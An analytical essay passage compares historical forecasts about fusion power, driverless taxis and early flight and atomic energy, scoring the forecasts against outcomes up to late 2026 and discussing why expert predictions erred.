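Cockcroft became more willing to forecast after an experiment seemed to succeed. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, held plasma for milliseconds, while earlier machines had held it for only microseconds. In August 1957 it began to give off neutrons, which fusion produces. At a press conference in January 1958, Cockcroft said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion (ITER, *Sixty years ago*, 2018). He told reporters that fusion power would take at least ten years and perhaps fifty, and Time quoted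 his best guess as "twenty plus". The minister R. A. Butler told Parliament that Cockcroft had perhaps erred "on the side of modesty" (Hansard).

Lyman Spitzer, who had founded the American programme, pointed out that the reported figures contradicted theory. Harwell physicists then measured which way the neutrons flew. Fusion in a hot gas sends neutrons out equally in all directions, but more of ZETA's flew in one direction, which reversed when the team reversed the current. Harwell withdrew the claim in May, and Time magazine concluded that fusion might be "farther away than had been hoped".

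Cockcroft's forecast hardly changed. In September 1958 he and Peter Thonemann, who led the ZETA team, agreed that it might well take ten years to reach breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as the fuel receives. They thought it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. Cockcroft's date was still about twenty years away, but he now expected only that answer by then, rather than electricity. Bhabha also kept roughly to his original date. When reporters at the second conference asked him how long was left, he answered "twenty minus two", according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

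Some officials were gloomier in private. A deputy head of the UN agency wrote in an internal memorandum that month that the conference had only confirmed what specialists already knew: industrial fusion was "very far away", if any of the methods tried so far would work at all.

Ten years later David Rose, an engineer at MIT, thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints the 1968 report, which described the field as "moving so well".

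| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion energy, reported as electric power | 1975 | No fusion power station, 51 years after the deadline |
| Cockcroft, January 1958: fusion power | 1968 to 2008, most likely soon after 1978 | None, 18 years after the latest date |
| Thonemann and Cockcroft, September 1958: breakeven | About 1968 | December 2022, using lasers |
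| Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, 1958: fusion power in use | 2000 | None, 26 years after the deadline |
| Rose, 1968: fusion power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | None, 23 years after the latest date |

Bhabha's words could also mean only that physicists would produce some fusion under controlled conditions. They achieved that well before 1975, though they put in far more energy than they got out.

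### Always thirty years away

People have long joked that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) gives a version based on sixty years in the field. When the research programmes were 10 years old, he was told to expect a reactor in 10 years. After 20 years the expected wait was 20 years, and after 30 it was 30. Under the steady-pace formula, researchers who expect a *t*-year-old programme to need another *t* years believe they are halfway to a reactor, as Turchi's colleagues apparently did for decades.

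He does not conclude that fusion will never arrive. Engineers used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Electric thrusters improved through frequent, quick trials, but a useful fusion experiment may be too large and expensive to repeat often.

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) tests whether the joke is true, using 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022 that estimated how many years away fusion power was. It separates forecasts of a demonstration plant, the first to send power to the grid, from forecasts of a commercial plant. Its headline figures are points on a curve fitted to the demonstration forecasts.

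| Year | Years away, on the fitted curve | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Takeda and his co-authors conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking". In their straight-line fits, the predicted wait falls by 0.25 years per calendar year for a demonstration plant and by 0.43 for a commercial one. (One sentence in the article swaps the two slopes.) Neither slope is statistically significant. If there were no underlying trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 21% of the time for demonstration plants and 17% for commercial ones. The curved fits are significant and show the forecasts becoming more pessimistic until the early 2000s and more optimistic afterwards.

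Even if the slopes are right, they reflect poorly on the forecasters. If a forecast date stays fixed, the wait falls by one year every year. A fall of 0.25 years per year means the expected date of a demonstration plant slipped by seven and a half years per decade. The date stopped moving only in the last decade of the table.

The data are also weak. Twelve entries only repeat the joke, and 11 of these are among the 26 entries for commercial plants. The review counts one of them as a 50-year forecast, although it comes from a book written "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away". An article by Stephen Dean appears twice, with its "another fifty years" counted once as 50 years and once as 70. A textbook also appears twice, in its 2005 and 2012 editions, which both forecast electricity "within 30 years". The curve's figure for 1992 depends heavily on the only demonstration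 entry before 2000, a 1989 report whose quoted words, that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", are in the past tense.

Takeda and colleagues argue that the jokes should be included because writers choose whether to say 30, 40 or 50 years, so their choice reflects their mood. This argument has some merit, and leaving the jokes out does not support the joke's claim that the predicted wait never changes. A straight line through the other 15 commercial entries falls faster, at about 0.6 years per year, but chance alone would produce such a slope about 23% of the time. The evidence is better for the years around 2020, when many of the entries come from official roadmaps and company plans.

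### The triple product

Fusion researchers have an objective measure of progress called the triple product. It is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and its confinement time, which is roughly how long the plasma keeps its heat. Nuclei collide more often in denser fuel, and in hotter fuel a collision is more likely to end in fusion. Longer confinement gives them more time to collide before the heat escapes. A magnetic machine burning deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, reaches breakeven at a triple product of roughly 10²¹ keV·s/m³ if the temperature is right, and a power station needs several times more. These thresholds follow from physics, so forecasters do not have to guess them.

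Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), by an anonymous plasma physicist, reports that the record doubled every 1.8 years between 1970 and 2000, rising about 100,000-fold in total. Most of this rise came from the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic machine of Soviet design that replaced ZETA's type after 1968.

Someone who extended the curve at that rate in 1995 would have expected ten times the record by 2001 and nearly fifty times by 2005, when, by the physicist's estimate, the trend would have produced a commercial reactor. The rise stopped almost at once. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists a 1996 result from Princeton's TFTR machine as still the best triple product of any tokamak. In 2008 the IAEA booklet still gave the 1.8-year doubling time and didn't mention that the rise had stalled.

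Researchers' own forecasts from the 1990s have held up much better than the trend model, which has been wrong for more than two decades. In the collection by Takeda and colleagues, a 1992 review article put fusion 40 or 50 years away, between 2032 and 2042, and a 1998 paper put a commercially acceptable product at least 50 years away, in 2048 or later. Both forecasts could still prove right.

The curve failed because it left out machine size. Researchers had improved the triple product partly by building bigger machines, since a larger plasma keeps its heat longer because the heat has further to travel to the edge. By the late 1990s they had done most of what they could with tokamaks up to about three metres in radius. The next step was ITER, an international reactor roughly twice that size, and no country would pay for such a machine alone. A warning was already public in 1995, the year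 of the imagined forecast, when Congress gave the US programme 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested and told it to expect level budgets at best, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

The triple product is also an imperfect measure. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but temperature has to be in the right range. Wurzel and Hsu point out that TFTR owed its record to exceptionally hot plasma. In 1997 JET, a European tokamak in England, achieved a higher gain (the ratio of fusion energy to the energy put into the fuel) without setting a triple product record. In 2023 JET released 69 megajoules in one run, more than any earlier fusion experiment. Its gain was only 0.37 because the aim was to sustain fusion for longer. The field therefore made some progress after 1996 that the curve does not show,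 though it did not produce a working reactor.

### The plan of 1976

ERDA, the US government's energy research agency, estimated in its *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) that a demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion from 1978 onwards, in 1978 dollars. The reactor could start operating between 1993 and 2005, depending on early funding and technical progress, and the reference case set a target of 1998.

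*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2005) explains that Congress adopted a similar goal in 1980, but the government never carried out the law. Budgets fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, and the country built no major new fusion machine after TFTR. The planners had also described a budget, which they called "fusion never", that would keep the existing laboratories open without building anything new. According to Astral Codex Ten, actual spending stayed below even that.

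The plan's 1998 date depended on the government spending certain sums. The government did not spend them, so nobody learned whether the date was realistic, and the plan did not fail as a forecast in the way that Bhabha's did. Actual spending roughly met the condition for only one scenario, "fusion never", which has been accurate so far. This is weak support for the planners, because someone who thought fusion impossible at any price would have predicted the same thing.

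The dates were still misleading as forecasts of when fusion would arrive, because they depended on funding and the planners didn't estimate the probability of getting it. Officials repeated the mistake in 1990, when another plan put a demonstration plant in 2020 if annual budgets rose to about $600 million by the mid-1990s. Congress cut the budget at that time instead.

Many fusion researchers blame the whole delay on money. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, writes that for much of the time the field was "funded at a sub-critical level" and that its budgets roughly followed the price of oil. He directs a university fusion centre, so he has an interest in this explanation, but the budget record supports much of it. Underfunding cannot explain the forecasts of the 1950s, which were wrong about plasma physics, or what happened at the best-funded laser laboratory.

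### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses 192 laser beams to heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium at the cylinder's centre. The government spent about $3.5 billion on the facility, mainly for nuclear weapons research. Its designers relied on detailed simulations of the implosion. These were causal models, built from the physics of radiation and fluids and adjusted to match experiments on much less powerful lasers. In the simulations, the capsule ignited (fusion heated the fuel enough to spread the reaction) and released several times the energy of the laser pulse.

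The laboratory finished the laser in 2009 and planned to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. By then, its best shots had released only a few thousand joules of fusion energy from laser pulses of more than a million joules. The implosions were less even than in the simulations, and material from the capsule mixed into the hot fuel and cooled it. The pressure at the centre was well below what the design required. Small imperfections grow rapidly during an implosion, so modest errors in the model led to an enormous error in the predicted energy.

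Ignition took another decade of changes to the capsules, the cylinder and the laser pulse. On 5 December 2022 a shot released about 1.5 times the energy that the laser delivered, according to Wurzel and Hsu. Based on its simulations, the laboratory had expected ignition in three years, but it took more than thirteen. Relative to the length of the forecast, this was a larger error than Bhabha's had been by then.

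The simulations were still useful. Researchers corrected them against each round of experiments and used them to design better shots, and by April 2025 the gain had reached 4.13. The simulations' designers were also right that a laser of about this size could ignite a capsule. The mistake was trusting a timetable based on the simulations before anyone had tested them under the relevant conditions. Spitzer's doubts about ZETA were a safer use of theory because he only had to show that the reported numbers were inconsistent, whereas a simulation had to get every important process right to predict ignition.

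### Fusion in late 2026

NIF remains the only facility to have passed breakeven. It had achieved ignition ten times by May 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*. In the same article, Tammy Ma of Livermore says no other approach has come close on energy gain. NIF is still far from working as a power station. Its gain is measured against only the laser light that reaches the target, and the lasers draw far more electricity than the fusion releases. They also fire one to three times a day, while a power station would need about ten shots a second.

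ITER is still under construction in southern France. In 2022 its schedule had experiments starting in 2025 and full operation in 2035. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium to 2039. ITER should release ten times the energy put into its plasma, but it will not generate electricity.

More than fifty private companies are also working on fusion. One of the leaders, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a smaller tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts, with stronger magnets made from newer superconductors. It originally planned to finish construction in 2025 and later scheduled first operation for 2027. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

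The physicist in Astral Codex Ten estimated the chances that fusion projects would reach a gain above five, either held steadily or repeated every second. The physicist gave SPARC a 30% chance by 2025 and a 70% chance by 2030. SPARC missed the first date, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.09, which is respectable. The physicist gave ITER a 50% chance by 2035, but its new schedule all but rules that out. The physicist also gave an 80% chance that some project would succeed before 2035, which now depends mostly on private companies.

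Takeda, who co-founded a fusion engineering company, told Gizmodo that the largest obstacle is no longer plasma physics alone. A power station also has to breed its own tritium, survive years of radiation, allow robots to repair it and sell electricity at a competitive price. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others, and the triple product measures none of them. Builders also cannot learn from making millions of small units, as the makers of solar panels did. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs another fusion company, expects that within about ten years a machine will produce more energy than all its equipment consumes. Ma was less specific, saying that fusion was worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five", the same range of ten to fifty years that Cockcroft gave in January 1958.

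## Self-driving cars

Inventors have demonstrated cars with nobody at the wheel since 1925. In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues quote the technology researcher Jameson Wetmore, who observed that at every point in the past 50 years someone had said such cars were "just 20 years in our future". People say much the same about fusion, but driverless cars now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, so forecasters' dates can be compared with events. The results depend heavily on what each forecaster meant by a self-driving car.

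Engineers grade automation by level. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a certain area or in certain weather. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could, and no company claims to have one.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, started a driverless taxi service in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. It reached its tenth metropolitan area on 24 February 2026, when it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (Associated Press, 2026). It had 14 at the start of September, after adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas became the 15th two weeks later (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur*). On 20 October, Herger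 (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, still counted 15 and put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars.

The date of the tenth city depends on what counts as a service. The four cities that opened in February took only invited riders at first (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026), and San Antonio did not open to everyone until October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). If only cities where anyone can hail a car count, the tenth came later in 2026 at the earliest. Wide use is much further away, since only about one in 60,000 of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States belongs to Waymo.

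### Forecasts in print and from industry

Agrawal and colleagues searched for forecasts about passenger cars published between 1990 and September 2022. They read 633 papers and reports in full and found forecasts in 100, but most of these had copied their dates from other sources. The team traced the dates to their original sources and ended up with 67 timelines from 43 sources. A reader who found the same date in several papers could easily have mistaken one person's guess for a consensus.

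The team also collected forecasts by companies and their executives from newspapers and press releases.

| Type of forecast | Number | Median years until the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Published sources: cars that people can buy or use | 27 | 6 |
| Industry: private cars | 20 | 4.5 |
| Industry: ride-hailing, taxis and delivery | 10 | 3.5 |
| Industry: technology ready | 6 | 1.5 |

The six-year figure is somewhat optimistic because the team used the earlier date when a source gave a range. Seven sources also gave a later date, and the median of those was ten years. Forecasts also differed by goal, with a median of five years for Level 4 cars and 13 for Level 5.

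Agrawal and colleagues found that no forecast of mass deployment had come true by September 2022. They list 36 industry forecasts and mark 23 as missed, including two for 2022, although that year had three months left. But in many of the published sources, the forecast was only that people would be able to buy or use a self-driving car, which is a much weaker claim. Someone who said in 2014 that such a car was six years away was right if a taxi service in part of one city counts, but wrong if people had to be able to buy the car.

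Forecasts of widespread use look much worse. Most of those expressed as a share of all vehicles were for 10–25% by 2030. In the United States, 10% would be about 26 million cars, nearly 6,000 times the size of Waymo's fleet in October 2026.

The industry sample was not systematic, so the gap between 6 years and 4.5 might partly reflect which statements the team found. Still, executives had a reason to name early dates, because their forecasts helped to sell cars and attract investors. Six Tesla forecasts between 2016 and 2021 each put a major step towards full self-driving no more than two years away, and all six failed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that many buyers paid Tesla in advance for software that would supposedly let their cars work as taxis. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also tracks twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. By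 the end of 2025, eighteen were due and none had come true.

Some executives were pessimistic. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2018 that Level 5 cars would never exist. In 2022 the company Zoox said the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away, but it began charging for driverless rides in Las Vegas four years later.

Chris Urmson, a researcher and executive, led the engineering of Google's self-driving car and later ran the self-driving company Aurora. Agrawal and colleagues recount that in 2014 he predicted his son would never need a driving licence, because self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2019, when the boy would be old enough to drive. In 2019 he said there might be thousands of self-driving vehicles on the road by 2024. Waymo had about 1,500 in May 2025 and over 4,000 by October 2026, so the second forecast was only a year or two early if Waymo's cars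 are the test. Both forecasts looked five years ahead, but Urmson had lowered the goal from cars everywhere to thousands of them, much as Cockcroft had done with fusion in 1958.

### Christiano's bets

These forecasts support the common story that the experts were far too optimistic, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came across experts who were not. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He gave a probability of 60% in April 2016, 50–60% by mid-2017, and below 50% in 2018.

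Christiano lost the bet. At the deadline only Phoenix clearly qualified, and Waymo did not reach its tenth metropolitan area for another two and a half years. The people he knew in the field had tended to think that even 30% was too high, and three who worked on self-driving cars had told him that 50% seemed crazy. His forecast of 60% had a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better), while forecasts of 30% and 10% would have scored 0.09 and 0.01.

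One outcome cannot show that the sceptics were well calibrated. Christiano thinks in hindsight that a probability of 30–40% would have been reasonable, and that 10% would have been about as bad as 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the subject. He concluded that experts know a lot more about obstacles than they can easily put into words, which is a good argument for taking their sense of progress seriously.

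The evidence for widespread scepticism is thin: one man's recollection of conversations, including some with people who wanted to bet against him. It is also consistent with the review by Agrawal and colleagues, because a researcher could expect a first commercial service within six years and still doubt that ten cities would have one within seven years. Researchers who expected slow progress may also have had less reason to publish a date, as Muehlhauser suspected of the early AI sceptics. It is therefore fair to say that the executives' public forecasts were too optimistic, but there is little evidence that the engineers' private forecasts were.

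After losing, Christiano made another forecast, warning that he knew only what companies had announced. His median was that people could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities within two and a half years, by about the start of 2026. If invitation-only services count, Waymo was operating in at least ten of them by early September 2026, including Denver and San Diego. Orlando is not among the 50 largest. The forecast was therefore at most about eight months early. It was easier than his first, because by 2023 Waymo had a working service and only had to extend it.

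### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. By then he had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years, and he based the dates on his sense of how fast ideas, hype and new products spread. Many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but had been slightly too optimistic overall.

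| Prediction about driverless taxis | Earliest year | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo began in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
| In ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026 |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| In one major US city, picking up and dropping off anywhere within an area | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looks like this, but Brooks does not count it |

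The prediction about ten cities was impressive. Brooks gave 2025 as the earliest year seven years in advance, when executives were promising driverless cars by 2020 or 2021, and the tenth city came just over a year after that date. (He also expected people to drive the same cars at other times, which is not how Waymo works.)

However, "no earlier than" predictions are fairly safe for a sceptic, because they fail only if something happens early. If driverless taxis had never appeared, all four in the table would have been correct. When Brooks says he was too optimistic, he means events are running well behind his earliest dates. For example, he predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. He now doubts they will reach even 12% that year, so his prediction will be correct but was not very informative.

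Brooks also grades his predictions using a strict definition of "driverless" that favours him. He does not count a taxi as driverless if a person elsewhere sometimes helps it, as happens with Waymo's cars. He wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, and that it had arrived eight years ahead of that date. Most passengers would call a car with nobody in the front seats driverless, and by that standard his prediction about the most useful kind of taxi was far too pessimistic.

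Brooks has some grounds for his grade. In 2018 people generally took "self-driving" to mean that a car needed no further human input, and companies expected to save money by not employing drivers. Remote staff reduce that saving. Brooks also states his reason openly, so readers can regrade the prediction themselves. But his prediction would have badly misled someone who wanted to know in 2018 when they could hail an empty car in San Francisco.

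He judged his AI prediction more leniently. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would gain general recognition between 2023 and 2027, and that someone would already have published the idea. He counts this as correct because large language models took off in 2023 and a 2017 paper had introduced the design behind them. He admits that he was lucky with the date and did not foresee that the next big thing would be language models. But language models are a form of deep learning, so the prediction has not come true as he worded it.

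Brooks is also still sceptical about language models. He argues that they produce text that sounds like an answer, that more training does not necessarily improve them, and that useful products will depend on tools that restrict what they do. When he first used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed programming instructions that relied on non-existent functions. He accepts that coding assistants have since made real progress, but he calls coding a narrow field. Karpathy had already handed most of his coding to agents a month before Brooks wrote this. Brooks was right about the spread of robot taxis, but that is weak evidence that he can judge how fast language models are improving.

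### A forecasting tournament

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran a public tournament on vehicle technology from July 2017 to August 2018. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, eight of them about self-driving cars. On six of the eight, the crowd leaned towards optimism for the first half of the question period. Only three of the eight outcomes pointed to progress.

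In mid-January 2018, the crowd gave a 90% chance that California would have fewer than ten reported crashes involving self-driving cars in the first half of the year. There were 26. The crowd also initially gave about a 70% chance that General Motors would test a self-driving car in New York City by April, which it did not do. Both forecasts moved towards the right answer as news came in. Updating on news is a useful skill, but it does not help someone who needs a forecast several years ahead.

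The crowd's biggest miss was in the other direction. Forecasters initially gave a chance of around 75% that Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018, but later lowered it to 15%. The organisers then resolved the question as "yes" in March, which gives the final forecast a Brier score of 0.72. They counted a programme for selected riders and allowed an employee in the car as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. Under a stricter definition, the answer would have been "no" and the 15% forecast would have scored 0.02.

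Kapoor and colleagues do not score the self-driving questions separately. The ten leading forecasters had Brier scores between 0.13 and 0.36 across all the questions they answered, compared with medians of 0.34 to 0.43. Good Judgment's scale runs from 0 to 2, so these scores look worse than those calculated above. Picking the best ten of 1,600 forecasters after the event partly rewards luck, but three of the ten were also in the top ten in the 2016 tournament, which suggests that some of the difference was skill.

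### Why a smooth ride says little

Most driving is easy, so even a mediocre self-driving car handles most miles well. The rest involves a very large number of situations that are each rare. Brooks describes one on the steep street outside his house in San Francisco, where a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a lorry. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past the overhanging load, apparently without noticing the driver. Brooks stood in front of the car to push it back, but it tried twice more before turning round, probably with help from a remote operator. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

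Rare situations can also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that this was safe. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. That day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service.

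A simple model shows how far a good demonstration can be from a reliable product. Suppose the most common kind of difficulty comes up once a mile, the second most common once every four miles, the third once every nine, and the *n*th once every *n*² miles. These numbers are invented, but the general pattern is right. A car that can handle the *n* most common kinds then needs help about once every *n* miles.

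| Kinds of difficulty the car can handle | Miles per intervention | Chance of a ten-mile ride without help | How often the next kind comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | About 40% | Every 120 miles |
| 100 | 100 | About 90% | Every 10,000 miles |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.9% | Every 100 million miles |

With 100 kinds of problem solved, the car completes nine out of ten short demonstrations. If the goal is 10,000 miles per intervention and each kind takes the same effort to solve, the engineers have done 1% of the work, though a passenger might conclude that it is nearly finished. The engineers also have to find the remaining problems, and the next one on the list appears only once in 10,000 miles of driving.

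In this model, each tenfold improvement takes ten times as much work as the last, whereas Karpathy's "march of nines" assumes that each takes the same amount. He could be right if solving one situation also helps the car with many others, as engineers hope it will when they train a system on examples instead of writing a rule for each case. The model still explains why a passenger's impression is poor evidence. A car that fails once every ten miles on average has a 5% chance of completing a 30-mile ride without a failure, so a failure rate that high is still plausible after one flawless ride. Ruling out a rate of one failure per million miles with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure.

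### Whether miles per intervention would have forecast better

Records of miles per intervention would have corrected some of these impressions. A passenger on a short ride can barely tell a car that needs help every 100 miles from one that needs it every 10,000, but a log of interventions shows the difference. An engineer who plotted the figure over several years could also have seen whether it was rising by a constant amount or a constant multiple. But like the triple product in fusion, the figure can mislead anyone who ignores how researchers are improving it. A company can raise its figure by driving on easier roads, and the figure drops when the company moves to a harder city.

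The larger problem is deciding how many miles between interventions are enough. Brooks reports a belief that driverless taxis request remote help every few miles, though the companies do not publish the rate. A forecaster who thought a taxi service would need thousands of miles between interventions might therefore have concluded that Waymo could not operate yet. Waymo could operate anyway because a car that cannot handle a situation can often stop and wait for advice. Waymo's own analysis of 127 million miles found about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. A car can apparently request help often and still be safer than a human driver, so a useful forecast would have had to separate dangerous failures from requests for advice. The requests matter more for cost, and Brooks expects them to determine whether the taxis make a profit.

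No measure of reliability would have captured everything that delayed the taxis. In California, companies needed permits to charge passengers. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, was running a public service in San Francisco when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. Cruise had not been fully open about its safety problems, so an outsider who relied on its figures could have missed the danger.

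Counting cities avoids having to choose a threshold, since the forecasts were about cities, but the count becomes useful only once a service is spreading. Waymo went from three cities at the start of 2025 to five a year later. Growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached ten in May 2027, about 15 months later than it did. The company's announced plan to add five cities in 2026 was a better guide, and Brooks had trusted it because Waymo usually kept its promises. From the start of 2025 to October 2026, the number of cities doubled about every nine months. If that continues, Waymo will reach 50 in early 2028, close to the earliest date that Brooks gave ten years before.

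## Famous single forecasts, from flight and fission to deep learning

A few remarks by scientists come up in most arguments about technological forecasting. Writers who think experts are too cautious quote Wilbur Wright on flight and Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy, while those who think experts are too bold quote Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists. Some of the original remarks are more hedged than the popular versions.

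### Flight

In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". They flew two years later, and he said the shock had put him off all predictions. Great Aviation Quotes, an online collection, traces the passage to his speech accepting a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. The evidence for the forecast is therefore Wright's memory of a private conversation seven years earlier, which he told as a joke against himself.

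The number may be imprecise, but Wright probably was discouraged. The glider the brothers tested in summer 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, measured many wing shapes themselves and designed a much better glider. Wright's forecast reflected how far away flight looked at a low point in the project, and it was out of date within months.

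### Atomic energy

Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable the Otago Daily Times printed two days later, reports that he called hopes of atomic energy "moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature, gives the phrase as "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a fuller version, in which he was talking about using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

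In that version, Rutherford's statement was correct for 1933. But his biographer A. S. Eve printed another passage from the speech, in which Rutherford wrongly forecast that we were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

Rutherford was right that firing protons at lithium nuclei would never produce power. His colleagues at Cambridge had split the nuclei this way, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. But as he explained in a 1936 lecture, only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times the energy they got out. He was less sure about other methods. Badash and colleagues report that around 1930 he told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In the 1936 lecture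 he said that neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce slow ones without using much energy.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the 1933 speech and started looking for a way round the problem. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, so if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

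Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate, beryllium, did not work, and in 1938 his experiments ruled out indium. On 21 December he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he "couldn't make the process work", as he recalls in his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*. He had given up in the same month that chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, which offered a way to make a chain reaction. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his request.

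Szilard is also the source for Enrico Fermi's early doubts, in an account that first appeared in *Reminiscences* (1968), 29 years after the event. Around the start of February 1939, the physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi that Szilard expected uranium to give off neutrons and wanted physicists to keep the matter secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and a chain reaction, which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

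Fermi took the idea seriously. He had thought of it independently and was preparing an experiment to test it. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, and Fermi's own experiment soon confirmed them. His 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, which is poor, but he gave it up after about a month. Fermi ran the first chain reaction in December 1942.

We cannot score Szilard, because he gave no probability. He wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the possibility down and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard's other forecasts were mixed. In January 1939 he doubted that nuclear power would be cost-effective, and in March he thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a recent retelling from If Anyone Builds It for readers interested in AI risk, goes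 almost directly from his idea in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!". It leaves out the failed elements and the withdrawn patent. With those included, Szilard seems less prophetic, because his idea was good but depended on someone else's discovery.

### Clarke's first law

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned stories like Rutherford's into a rule. According to his first law, published in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is "almost certainly right", and one who calls it impossible is "very probably wrong". Clarke defined "elderly" in physics as over thirty, though not very seriously.

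Rutherford was 62 in 1933 and fits the second half well enough. So does Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who was about 60 when he wrote that people were "powerless to do any titanic physical damage" with the energy of atoms. Wright and Fermi do not fit, because they were 34 and 37 and neither said the thing was impossible.

The first half of Clarke's law is almost impossible to disprove, because a claim that something is possible has no deadline. John Cockcroft was 60 when he told reporters in 1958 that fusion power was probably about twenty years away. The law would have supported his belief that fusion power was possible, but it doesn't help predict the date. The apparent accuracy of the second half, about impossibility, also depends on which claims people remember. Physicists have correctly told many inventors that their perpetual-motion machines would not work, but nobody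 collects those forecasts.

### Can the builders feel it coming?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, draws a different lesson from Wright and Fermi. He argues that people who say a technology is "fifty years away" are usually expressing that they do not see how to build it, and that this feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He accepts that people who said "decades" were often right, but argues that they would have said so even if the breakthrough had been close, so their forecasts should barely change our estimate.

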